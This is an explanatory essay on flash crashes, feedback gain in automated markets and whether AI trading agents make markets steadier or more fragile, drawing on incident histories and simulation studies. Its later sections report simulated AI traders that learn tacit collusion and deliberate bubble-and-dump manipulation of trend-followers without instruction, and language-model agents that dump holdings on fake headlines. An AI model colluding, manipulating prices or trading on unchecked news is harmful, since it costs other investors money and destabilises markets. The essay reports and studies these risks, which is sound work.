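The losses fell mainly on Knight, however. Dozens of shares moved by more than 5%, and some investors got worse prices while others got better ones. But other firms had no reason to copy Knight's error. When Knight pushed a share too high, they could profit by selling to it, which pushed the price back down. Knight needed an emergency rescue within days and merged with a rival the following year, while the market as a whole carried on. This was a terrible failure but not a runaway interaction, in the terms used earlier for guns and algorithms.

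### A false report, a calm bond market and midnight in London

Three other events show that the mix of causes can vary. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% in roughly two minutes, briefly erasing more than $130 billion of the value of American shares. It recovered a few minutes later, after the agency and the White House denied the story. The error came from outside the market, but programs that scan headlines and people who trade quickly on them acted on it before anyone could check it. Speed also helped with the correction, since traders learned almost as quickly that the report was false.

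The market for US government bonds, one of the largest and most liquid in the world, had a similar shock without any false news. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points in about six minutes and then rose back about as quickly. This corresponds to a price change of roughly 1.4%, which is very large for these bonds in so short a time. Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but a joint study by five American authorities found no single cause. The number of standing orders had fallen sharply beforehand, as banks pulled back and automated trading firms offered smaller amounts. The automated firms kept trading and made up more than half of the volume. Speed seems to have contributed mainly by letting them reduce their offers as soon as the risk increased.

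Sterling fell about 9% against the dollar shortly after midnight in London on October 7, 2016, and soon regained much of the loss. The Bank for International Settlements considered the time of day an important factor, because few people trade sterling then and some of the traders on duty had less experience with it and lower risk limits. When the Chicago exchange automatically paused its sterling futures, some firms lost a price they used to check their own quotes and stopped quoting. The 2010 pause had preceded a recovery, but this one seems to have made the fall worse, because trading continued everywhere else. Thin liquidity caused most of the fall, and automated selling and the automated withdrawal of quotes made it faster.

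### Thousands of tiny crashes

Small flash crashes might reveal how large ones work, if the large ones are just unusually big examples of something common. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues counted every time an American share price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the market.

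The shortest events had a different statistical pattern from the longer ones, and the pattern changed at durations close to the time a person needs to react. For comparison, Johnson's team cited an estimate that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds to realise that the king is in danger. They inferred that when events are too fast for people to react, trading machines interact only with one another and tend to crowd into the same few strategies.

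Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon proposed a more mundane explanation, involving intermarket sweep orders, in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012). American rules normally stop an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange is showing. A trader in a hurry can use an intermarket sweep order to send orders to several exchanges at once. The trader must take the best price on each exchange, but the rules don't protect the next-best prices.

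Suppose exchange A has bids for 100 shares at $20.00, 100 at $19.90 and 100 at $19.70. Exchange B has bids for 100 at $20.00 and 5,000 at $19.99. A trader sends an order to sell 300 shares to A and 100 to B. This satisfies the rule, because the trader has taken B's best bid. But the last 100 shares on A sell for $19.70, a fall of 1.5%, while B still has bids for 5,000 at $19.99. The next trade is likely to be back near $19.99, so the record shows a tiny crash and recovery.

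Golub and his colleagues attributed about two-thirds of the small crashes they examined to orders of this kind. One such order can cause a crash without any chain of reactions, which weakens the case that these crashes come from machines reacting to one another. These orders don't explain every crash, and machines may well have sent them. Still, we can infer little from a count of 18,520 events about how often machines trigger each other.

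*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), by Jonathan Brogaard and five colleagues, examines the most extreme ten-second price moves in a group of large shares on Nasdaq in 2008 and 2009. When a single share moved sharply, high-frequency firms on average traded against the move, which steadied the price. The paper found little evidence that these firms caused such moves. But when several shares moved sharply at once, the firms took more liquidity than they supplied.

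A limit on total risk could explain the difference. A firm that will risk at most $5 million overall can buy $1 million of a single falling share and stay well within its limit. If 20 shares fall together, buying $1 million of each would leave it with $20 million of very similar risk, so it has to stop buying early or start selling. Such a limit is consistent with Kirilenko's finding that fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts. Fast traders do make markets safer during the common, single-share shocks, so a regulator who measured only those could wrongly conclude that they make markets safer in general.

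### A market that never closes

Cryptocurrencies trade continuously, and many of their prices can fall together. On Friday, October 10, 2025, President Trump unexpectedly announced large tariffs on Chinese imports. Within 24 hours, exchanges had forcibly closed more than $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). This was the largest one-day total on record.

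Most of these positions were perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. A trader might put up $1,000 as collateral to control $10,000 of Bitcoin. If the price falls by 10%, the collateral is gone, so the exchange's computer sells the position a little earlier, for instance after a 9% fall, without waiting for the trader to wake up and add money. The worst of the selling began at 20:50 Universal Time, when the New York Stock Exchange had closed for the weekend and it was nearly 5 a.m. on Saturday in Hong Kong.

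Sometimes the price falls too fast for the exchange to sell in time. If it falls 15% below the starting level, the trader in this example has lost $1,500 but put up only $1,000. An insurance fund pays the missing $500. When the fund runs out, many exchanges turn to auto-deleveraging, which means closing winning traders' positions so that the exchange doesn't owe them money it doesn't have. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) notes that several exchanges did this at the same time on October 10 and 11.

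On one of them, Hyperliquid, about $2 billion in closures that day were concentrated in five minutes, according to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026). Such closures can hurt careful traders too. Somebody who holds one coin and bets against another to reduce risk may have the profitable position closed and be left with the other.

Forced selling can feed on itself, since each sale lowers the price and a lower price uses up the collateral of the next group of traders. Hyperliquid records its trades on a public ledger, so researchers can, unusually, measure how strong this effect was. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) estimated how far a dollar of forced selling moved the price and how much new forced selling a given fall set off.

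In the worst half hour, $100 million of forced selling pushed the price down by about 0.33%, which forced roughly another $20 million of sales. Those sales would force another $4 million, and then less than $1 million, so the original $100 million would grow to about $125 million. Another of his methods, which compares the selling in the first half hour with the total, gives an even smaller increase of 14%.

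So the chain reaction on this exchange was real but weak. A chain reaction that built up slowly would also have spread out the selling, but 88% of the forced sales that reached the order book after 20:50 did so within half an hour. Many positions were already close to their limits, and the news itself pushed the price past them. Leverage caused most of the damage, and the liquidation programs did in minutes the selling that might otherwise have taken days.

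Hyperliquid also slows crashes in an unusual way. The exchange runs a fund that takes over positions the market can't absorb, which keeps them off the order book. In the worst minute, traders lost $641 million of positions, and the order book had to absorb only $64 million of them. Garcia Seuma expects the feedback to be stronger on exchanges without such a fund.

That would be difficult to check on Binance, a much larger exchange, because it has stopped publishing its record of individual liquidations, according to Garcia Seuma's *Where does the criticality live?* (2026). Binance also valued some of its customers' collateral at prices from its own market. When those prices collapsed that day, customers lost positions they could otherwise have kept. Binance later paid $283 million in compensation.

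The measurement also leaves out effects that spread between exchanges. A forced sale on Binance lowers the price on Hyperliquid within moments, because arbitrageurs trade on both. This can force sales on Hyperliquid that lower the price on Binance again. The chain reaction could therefore be stronger across the whole market than on any single exchange. In six of the seven crypto crashes that Garcia Seuma compared, the prices of different coins had been moving somewhat separately, then suddenly began to move almost as one. Brogaard and his colleagues found that fast traders stop helping under these conditions.

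Liquidity on Hyperliquid disappeared only after most of the selling was over. Late that evening, a dollar of forced selling moved the price about 70 times as far as it had in the worst half hour, but few positions were left to liquidate. If the market had been that thin at 20:50, with all of those positions still open, each dollar of forced selling would have set off about $14 more, by the same arithmetic.

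## Why do some fast interactions run away while others settle?

The feedback gain is the size of each reaction relative to the one that set it off. A disturbance dies out if the gain is below one and grows if it is above one. The chain reaction on Hyperliquid was weak because each dollar of forced selling set off only about 20 cents more, a gain of about 0.2.

### The arithmetic of a chain reaction

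Suppose each forced sale triggers n more on average. One sale leads to n sales in the next round, n² in the round after that, and so on. If n is below one, the total is:

1 + n + n² + n³ + … = 1/(1 − n)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the original shock, and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The total rises steeply as the gain approaches one. Increasing the gain from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the multiplier only from 2 to 2.2, but increasing it from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the multiplier from 10 to 20. The chain also takes longer to die out. At a gain of 0.5, the fourth round of reactions is about 6% of the original shock. At 0.9, the reactions take about 26 rounds to shrink to that size.

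If n is one or more, the sum has no limit, although in practice something runs out, such as the positions left to sell. But n is only an average. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of data from the Chicago exchange, points out that one event in an explosive system therefore might not start an endless chain. If the number of reactions to each event varies at random around an average of 1.5, about two chains in five die out. An unstable system may therefore survive several shocks unharmed, and its operators may conclude that it is safe.

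The formula doesn't mention time. A gain of 0.5 doubles a shock whether each round takes a day or a microsecond.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Two sellers offered new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

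Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he watched the prices rise every day and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook had a long record of good customer ratings, but Eisen guesses that it didn't have the book. If somebody ordered it, bordeebook would have to buy a copy elsewhere, so its price had to cover that cost.

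Multiplying the two numbers gives about 1.268, so each round raised both prices by about 26.8%, and they doubled roughly every three days. When Eisen's laboratory found the listing, bordeebook's price was about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds took it to $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed with $134.97. Nobody recorded the starting price, but a climb from $134.97 to the peak would take about 51 rounds, or just over seven weeks.

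If the programs had repriced every second, those 51 rounds would have taken 51 seconds. After two minutes the price would have passed $300 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

The price would have exploded eventually at any repricing speed. Slower repricing would have given people more time to notice, but that would have helped only if they were looking. Starting from $134.97, the price would have taken about six weeks to reach the level at which Eisen's laboratory found it.

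If profnath had charged 25% less than its rival, the product of the two rules would have been 0.95, and both prices would have drifted down towards zero instead of exploding, which isn't sensible either. Neither rule referred to anything outside the pair, such as what a customer might pay, so there was no price at which they could settle. A maximum price in either program would have ended the climb, however fast the programs ran.

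### When faster is steadier

Speed can also help machines that correct errors. Suppose a share price is 10 pence too high. Every second, traders who notice the gap sell enough to lower the price by k times the gap they see. If k is 0.5, they close half of the gap each second. If k is 1, they close all of it at once. If k is 1.5, they overshoot, so that the price is 5 pence too low, then 2.5 pence too high, and so on, but it still settles. Only at k = 2 does the price swing back and forth forever, and above 2 the swings grow. In symbols, if x is the gap:

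x(t + 1) = x(t) − k · x(t)

Now suppose the traders see the gap as it was one second earlier:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − k · x(t − 1)

The table shows the gap in pence when k is 1.5 in both cases.

| Second | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fresh information** | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| **One second old** | 10 | 10 | −5 | −20 | −12.5 | 17.5 | 36.3 |

When their information is old, the traders keep selling after the price has fallen far enough, because their screens still show the gap. The correction is then stable only up to k = 1, or about 0.62 if the information is two seconds old. Faster information therefore lets traders correct errors more forcefully without causing new ones.

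Acting faster can cause instability if information doesn't also arrive faster. Suppose the traders start acting ten times a second, but their information still takes a second to arrive. It is now ten steps old, and the limit for each correction, k, falls to about 0.15. Traders who kept k at 0.5, which was safe when they acted once a second, would cause growing swings. A headquarters that orders new strikes before it has seen the results of the last ones has a similar problem.

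Whoever corrects a disturbance also has to be quick compared with the machines that amplify it. If sellers react to one another every millisecond and a buyer needs ten minutes to get permission, the sellers can go through 600,000 rounds of selling before the buyer can act. In the 2010 Flash Crash, many potential buyers were in roughly this position.

### A hundred funds with the same threshold

The gain depends on what each participant does and on how similar the participants are. Suppose 100 funds each hold $1 million of a share and will sell it all if the price falls by a certain amount. Every $1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.05%.

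If the funds' thresholds are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, each 1% fall makes five funds sell, and their sales lower the price by another 0.25%, so the gain is 0.25. If all the thresholds lie between 5% and 7%, a 1% fall within that range makes 50 funds sell, which lowers the price by another 2.5%. The gain is then 2.5 within that range and zero outside it. The table shows the total fall in price.

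| | After a 4% shock | After a 6% shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds spread from 0% to 20%** | 5.3% | 8% |
| **Thresholds between 5% and 7%** | 4% | 11% |

The similar funds make the market calmer after the small shock and worse after the large one. Someone who had seen only small shocks would prefer the similar funds. After the large shock, the fall stops at 11% only because every fund has sold. This is a simple case of herding, in which many agents do the same thing at once because they use similar signals, models or rules.

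None of these funds does anything unreasonable. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) make the general point in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that good behaviour by each component doesn't guarantee a good result for the whole system. Testing one fund's program, however thoroughly, would not reveal the gain, which depends on the other 99 funds.

### Has trading become more self-exciting?

Eisen could work out both sellers' rules. A financial market contains thousands of secret programs, so researchers have to estimate the gain from the timing of price changes. They mostly use the Hawkes process, a model that seismologists apply to earthquakes and their aftershocks. It gives the rate of events at time t as:

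λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate at which outside causes, such as news, produce price changes. Each past event, at time tᵢ, adds an amount h that fades over time. The area under h is n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. n is also the share of all events that other events triggered. If n is 0.75, each outside event leads to three more on average, so three in four events come from inside the market.

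Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in the E-mini, the futures contract at the centre of the 2010 crash. They estimated n over windows of 10 to 30 minutes. It rose from about 0.3 in the late 1990s to between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007, as high-frequency trading spread, and peaked at 0.95 during the crash. Nine days before the crash, the price fell by a similar amount after a downgrade of Greek government debt, but n hardly changed. The measure therefore seemed to distinguish a fall caused by news from one in which price changes triggered further changes.

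Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, thought that the short windows caused the long-term rise. Traders reacted more slowly in 1998, so many of their reactions fell outside the same half hour. When the researchers fitted a model with long, slowly fading reactions to two months of data at a time, n was close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011. They then generated artificial data in which n was always 1 and only the reaction times got shorter. Using Filimonov and Sornette's method on these data, they found a steady rise much like the one in the real market.

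A simpler formula gives a similar result. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, count the price changes in many windows of equal length and estimate:

n ≈ 1 − √(mean/variance)

If events are unrelated, the variance equals the mean and n is zero. If the windows contain 50 events on average, with a variance of 800, n is 0.75. The estimate of n for the E-mini rises over the years if the window is fixed, but stays flat if the window halves every 18 months to match traders' faster reactions.

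Filimonov and Sornette had already objected to the finding that n is close to 1. Their paper *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) showed that changes in the background rate can look like self-excitation. The simpler formula has the same weakness. Suppose no event ever triggers another, but half of the windows are quiet, averaging 10 events, and half are busy, averaging 90. The mean is 50 and the variance is 1,650, so the formula gives 0.83 when the true value is zero. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) attributes spurious signs of long memory to such trends and shocks when they are left untreated. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* likewise treats an estimate of exactly 1 as a sign of a bad fit.

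In *The Excess Volatility Puzzle Explained by Financial Noise Amplification from Endogenous Feedbacks*, Sornette and Wehrli (2021) used a method that lets the background rate vary. They estimated a value of about 0.8 for the E-mini in 2019, roughly the same as the estimates from a decade earlier.

The way price data are recorded can also exaggerate how much one price change triggers others. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (Lee, 2026) examined the combined feed of the best prices on all American exchanges, using records from 2016 and 2017. When a price moves, one exchange's update often reaches the feed a fraction of a millisecond before another's, so the feed records two changes instead of one. In many heavily traded shares, about half of recorded changes were part of such short-lived states. Counting only prices that lasted at least a millisecond cut the measured excitation within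 one second to about a third. The remaining excitation ranged from 0.10 for Bank of America to 0.45 for Target. It roughly doubled on days when investors were reacting to a company's earnings, so the gain on an average day may be a poor guide to the gain on a bad day.

A high n doesn't necessarily mean a market is about to crash. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) puts n at about 0.95 in an electricity market, with little difference between calm and stressed periods. *Stochastic Modelling of High-frequency (HF) Crypto Limit Order Book (LOB)* (2026) gives 0.75 for bitcoin. These figures are usually based on counts of events, regardless of their size or direction. A market maker that lowers its bid by a penny and then restores it adds two events but causes no lasting fall in price. The gain of 0.2 on Hyperliquid is lower but more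 informative about crashes, because it is based on dollars of forced selling, all in one direction.

A crash can also happen when n is low. In the simulations in *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. III* (2026), buyers disappeared only when traders had borrowed money, and the estimate of n never rose much above 0.16.

It is therefore still unclear whether automation has made markets more self-exciting overall, but both camps agree that reactions come much sooner than they did in 1998. Even if n hasn't changed, a chain of reactions that once took an hour may now end before anyone notices it.

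### Why market makers leave together

The gain can also jump when the traders who normally absorb a disturbance stop doing so. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, November 2026) presents a model of how this could happen. Some traders in the model follow the herd, buying after a rise and selling after a fall. Others, called riders, try to profit by trading just ahead of the herd. Market makers earn a small margin for taking the other side but lose money when a trend continues.

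As the riders' capital grows, trends last longer, and eventually the margin no longer covers the market makers' losses. If some of them leave, trends last longer still and business becomes unprofitable for the rest, so they all leave at once. In Aldridge's worked example, they leave when the riders' capital reaches 0.51 in the model's units and return only when it falls below 0.21. At 0.4, market makers who are still trading will stay, but those who have left won't return, because the first to come back would face the long trends alone. Engineers call this dependence on past conditions hysteresis. The gap between the two thresholds, 0.30, is the amount of herd trading that the market makers could absorb.

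These thresholds come from parameters that Aldridge chose, not from market data. The damage in the example is also modest, since the average run of falling prices lengthens only from 3.0 to 3.4 periods when the market makers leave. But the model explains why a market might suddenly lose liquidity without any large new shock and stay thin after the pressure has eased.

Aldridge also shows that regulators can't tell from volatility, the usual measure of risk, whether feedback is making a market less stable. She compares two markets whose prices move by the same amounts equally often. Falls tend to be followed by more falls in the first market and by rises in the second. If the feedback is as strong as the typical effect of news, a run of falls lasts 6.3 periods on average in the first market and 1.2 in the second. Regulators therefore have to look at the order of price moves as well as their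 size.

### Tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied similar problems in factories and power stations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he identified two dangerous properties. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, there is little slack, and operators can't pause the process to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can usually fix a timetable mistake later. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thought that accidents in such systems were bound to happen occasionally, however careful the designers were.

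The two Amazon sellers had a day of slack in every round. Repricing every second would have coupled them tightly without changing either rule.

Perrow also noticed that tight coupling and complexity call for opposite kinds of management. A tightly coupled system requires central control and rehearsed responses because there is no time to improvise, while a complex one requires people on the spot who are free to investigate. Knight Capital's engineers had to investigate while their program kept trading, and their improvised repair spread the fault.

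Other researchers objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are complex and tightly coupled, yet have run for years with few serious accidents. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because almost any system looks complex after it has failed. It is probably more useful for estimating how much time people would have to intervene than for predicting which systems will fail.

### A checklist

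Four questions help to judge whether a group of fast machines is likely to run away.

1. How large is the gain under stress? A ship's gun firing at a missile has a gain of about zero, because shooting down one missile doesn't make others appear. Two programs that react to each other can have any gain at all, and it may be much higher when buyers are scarce.
2. How similar are the participants? Two programs from different suppliers may still have the same threshold, the same data feed or the same limit on losses. The owner of one program usually can't see the others' settings, so a regulator or an exchange may have to ask for them.
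3. How old is the correcting side's information when it acts, and does it act before the next round of reactions? Both delays should be measured in rounds, since a delay of one second is trivial for booksellers who reprice daily and very long for trading firms.
4. How many rounds will pass before somebody outside the system can stop it? With the booksellers' gain of 1.268, a brake that takes ten rounds lets the price grow elevenfold, and one that takes twenty lets it grow more than a hundredfold. With a gain of 0.9, the whole chain can never exceed ten times the original shock, even if the brake never works.

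## Do AI agents make fast markets steadier or more fragile?

A market's feedback gain depends on how its traders respond when prices fall. Some of those traders are now AI agents, which are programs, usually built on a large language model, that pursue a goal through steps nobody has specified beforehand. The program that sold futures in the 2010 Flash Crash followed one fixed rule about volume, but an agent can read the news, estimate what a share is worth and decide whether to sell.

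Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Small investors may be adopting AI agents faster. According to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), Robinhood, an American broker, had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September, though that figure doesn't show how much money the agents control.

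A language model that reasons before answering takes seconds or minutes, so it can't win the microsecond trading races in London. It can still act much sooner than a pension fund manager, and thousands of copies can act at the same time.

The Bank of England has become more worried over the past year. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in markets, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By November 2026 he was warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026) in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that month, said recent incidents had shown that agents were hard to control, individually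 and in groups. It also noted that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers.

These warnings are about what might happen, and most of the evidence comes from simulations. The Bank of England is running its own simulations, focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

### Thirty investors and a fund

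*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, describes one of the most detailed experiments. It tests whether AI investors start a run on a mutual fund, which works much like a run on a bank.

Fifty investors each own one share of the fund, worth €1. Twenty of them never leave. The other 30 are AI programs, and each must choose between redeeming its share for €1 now and staying invested. The fund's assets are hard to sell quickly, so it has to sell €1.25 of them for every €1 it pays out. The investors who stay bear that cost. If W investors redeem, each one who stays eventually receives:

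2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ measures how strong the fund's investments are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows what an investor receives by staying.

| | Nobody else redeems | 20 others redeem | All 29 others redeem |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak investments (θ = 0.4)** | €0.80 | €0.67 | €0.52 |
| **Middling (θ = 0.6)** | €1.20 | €1.00 | €0.79 |
| **Strong (θ = 0.8)** | €1.60 | €1.33 | €1.05 |

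Whatever the others do, an investor does better to redeem when θ is below 0.5 and to stay when θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, it should do what it expects most of the others to do, so either a calm market or a full run can be self-fulfilling.

The researchers first tested a single AI investor with no other investors involved. Both kinds of AI behaved almost perfectly, switching from redeeming to staying at about 0.5, so testing one program alone would have revealed none of the problems that followed.

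### Learning from a hot stove

Some of the investors used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each kept an estimate of the payoff from redeeming and from staying at each level of θ. After every round, it updated the estimate for the action it had taken, giving 90% of the weight to the old estimate and 10% to the latest payoff. It usually picked the action with the higher estimate, but sometimes picked at random to gain experience, and did so less often as training continued. The researchers ran the training 25 times, for 500,000 rounds each time.

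In the basic game, the Q-learning investors coordinated very well. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. An investor who assumed that each of the others would toss a coin to decide would use the same threshold.

The researchers then added a risk of default. The investments now paid double with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average payoff unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average should have ignored the change. But the Q-learning investors ran on the fund when θ was below about 0.85, even though each of them would have done better by staying whenever θ was above 0.77.

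Anand and colleagues explain this with the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. When θ is 0.8 and nobody redeems, staying pays €1.60 on average. If an investor starts with that estimate and each default cuts it by 10%, five defaults in a row would reduce it to €0.94, and redeeming for €1 would look better. Such a run happens only about once in 3,000 tries, but if each of the 25 levels of θ in the experiment came up equally often, the investor would face this one 20,000 times, which makes such a run likely.

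After such a streak, the investor redeems and reliably gets €1. It then sees what staying pays only in its increasingly rare experiments, so it has little chance to correct the mistake. Each departure also makes staying less attractive to the others. Once 29 have left, the last investor gets only €1.05 on average by staying, and a single default is enough to push an accurate estimate of that payoff below €1.

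When a default paid back 75 cents instead of nothing, with the same average return overall, the agents switched from redeeming to staying at a θ about 0.2 lower. A lower learning rate, which gives less weight to the latest payoff, delayed the runs but didn't remove their cause.

A trading firm could avoid some of this by letting its program keep experimenting, but the researchers consider endless experimentation unrealistic because it is expensive. Experimenting on historical data would be cheap, but that data can't show how other firms' new programs would respond. The result is therefore best read as a warning about one fairly crude way of learning, and real firms may use better methods.

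### Thirty copies that disagreed

The other investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1, a language model released in 2025 that writes out its reasoning before answering. Each copy received the same description of the game, including the payoff formula, and made one decision. The researchers set the model's randomness to the minimum.

All copies of the model redeemed when the investments were weak and stayed when they were strong. Default risk made almost no difference, because the model calculated the average payoff instead of learning from a series of losses. It therefore avoided the unnecessary runs that occurred among the Q-learning investors when θ was high.

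In the middle range, the copies disagreed. At θ = 0.55, staying pays if no more than 13 others redeem. The copies generally got this number right in their written reasoning but reached different conclusions about what the others would do. Some stayed because they assumed that everyone would see the benefit of staying together. Others redeemed because they assumed that everyone would play safe, treated the others' choices as coin tosses, or prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences in how the computers ran the model were enough to make identical copies choose differently.

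A better model wouldn't necessarily remove the disagreement, because the game has no single right answer in that range. The disagreement is also less harmful than a full run. If 15 of the 30 redeem at θ = 0.55, the investors who stay get €0.98 each, compared with €1.10 if nobody redeems. If all 30 redeem, the 20 who never leave get €0.69 each. A fund manager would still find it hard to decide how much cash to keep ready.

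The copies reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ instead of the true value. They all settled on the same kind of rule, redeeming if the estimate fell below a threshold. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a later summary by the same researchers, suggests such private information as a possible remedy. Private information makes runs easier to predict but doesn't end them. In theory the threshold is about 0.57, so investors still run on some funds where they would all have done better if everyone had stayed.

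The accuracy of the private estimates mattered more for Q-learning investors, who stayed close to the theory when the estimates were precise but redeemed too often when they were vaguer. Yang, an economist at the Swiss Finance Institute, similarly found that more accurate private information may make crises caused by AI traders less likely. He also found that these traders may settle on the crisis outcome more readily than people do.

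The experiment leaves out most of what makes a real run fast. Its language-model investors can't watch others leave, see a price fall or change their minds. The results also depend partly on wording, since fewer copies chose the action equivalent to redeeming when the researchers removed all mention of funds and money from the instructions. The experiment gives good reason to expect different kinds of AI to fail differently, but we can't tell from it how often either kind would start a run in a real market.

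### Speculators that lead the herd

The Q-learning investors coordinated on an outcome that hurt them all, but AI traders can also coordinate for profit. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2023) simulated speculators that had private information about an asset and learned to trade by trial and error. The speculators earned more than competition should allow, without agreeing or communicating with each other. In a presentation, Goldstein (2026) said that such collusion made markets less liquid and prices less informative.

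Those speculators reacted to current conditions. Later work adds planning, so each speculator considers how a trade will affect its future opportunities. The simulated market in Dou (2026), *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, also contains trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited money.

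A hypothetical example shows how planning could be profitable. A share is worth £100, and every ten shares bought or sold move its price by £1. Two speculators buy ten shares each, paying £101 a share on average and pushing the price to £102. Trend-followers respond by buying 20 shares for each pound of the rise, or 40 in all, which takes the price to £106. The speculators then sell their 20 shares for an average of £105 and make £80 between them.

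The price is then £104. When the trend-followers sell, the price falls back to £100, and they get an average of £102 for shares that cost them £104. They lose £80, the same amount the speculators gained. Without trend-followers, the speculators would have bought and sold at the same average price and made nothing.

The speculators would find this hard to keep up, because once the price reaches £106, each wants to sell before the other. The first to sell gets £105.50 a share on average, and the second gets £104.50. If one refuses to help start the bubble, the other can't easily punish it, because there is no bubble yet to spoil. Dou's simulated speculators still learned to buy together and sell together without communicating, using the price to tell whether the others were cooperating. They did this when trend-following was strong, and their trading made the market considerably more fragile.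 They also learned the reverse strategy, pushing the price too low and profiting from the recovery.

Human speculators can profit from trend-followers in the same way, as Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann described in 1990. The new finding is that programs learned the strategy through training, without instructions to manipulate anybody. This could cause problems for regulators, since collusion and manipulation cases often depend on evidence of an agreement or intent.

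The strategy works only if there are just a few well-informed speculators, the arbitrageurs don't have enough money to stop them, and the trend-followers keep following trends after they lose. These results come from simulations, so they show that AI traders can discover the strategy, but not that any have used it in a real market.

### Four hundred agents in a falling market

Wang and Saxena studied agents that cause trouble without coordinating. They gave three recent language models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, a position in a share and recorded how each traded it. All three sold everything after a single fake headline, and did the same after reading the false press release that in 2000 wiped $2.2 billion off the value of Emulex, an American technology company, in 16 minutes.

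The researchers then put hundreds of agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, a fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test without false news, the agents' model sold when prices fell, and a crash the size of the one in 2010 deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%.

Two features of the design account for much of the damage. Each agent sells its whole position in one order, and in the main test all the orders arrive within one decision cycle, the interval in which every agent makes a choice, so buyers have no time to return between sales. The agents resemble the hundred funds with similar thresholds in the earlier example, which made a large shock worse by all selling at once. Hard loss limits that operated outside the language model removed the effect, which suggests the agents' setup contributed at least as much as the models' judgement.

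The doubling depends on how much the agents own compared with how much other traders are willing to buy. The same 400 agents would hardly affect a market a hundred times as deep. If each of Robinhood's 150,000 agentic accounts held $5,000 of shares, they would own $750 million in total, less than a fifth of the value of the futures sale in 2010. Selling those shares would be unlikely to crash the whole market if they were spread over thousands of companies, but could easily crash the share price of one small company if they were concentrated there.

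Real agents would also differ from one another more than these do. Some owners would tell their agents to buy after a fall or to sell gradually, and the agents' decisions wouldn't all arrive together. The 17.3% figure therefore shows what could happen if many agents behaved in the same harmful way and made up a large part of the market. It isn't a forecast.

A more practical concern is missing safeguards. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, the most popular of which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. None of the papers described an agent that both traced news to its source and checked it against other sources before trading on it. None of the seven designs with published code enforced a loss limit outside the language model. Companies that sell trading agents may have added these protections, but anyone who copied the published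 code unchanged would not have them.

### How much variety is there?

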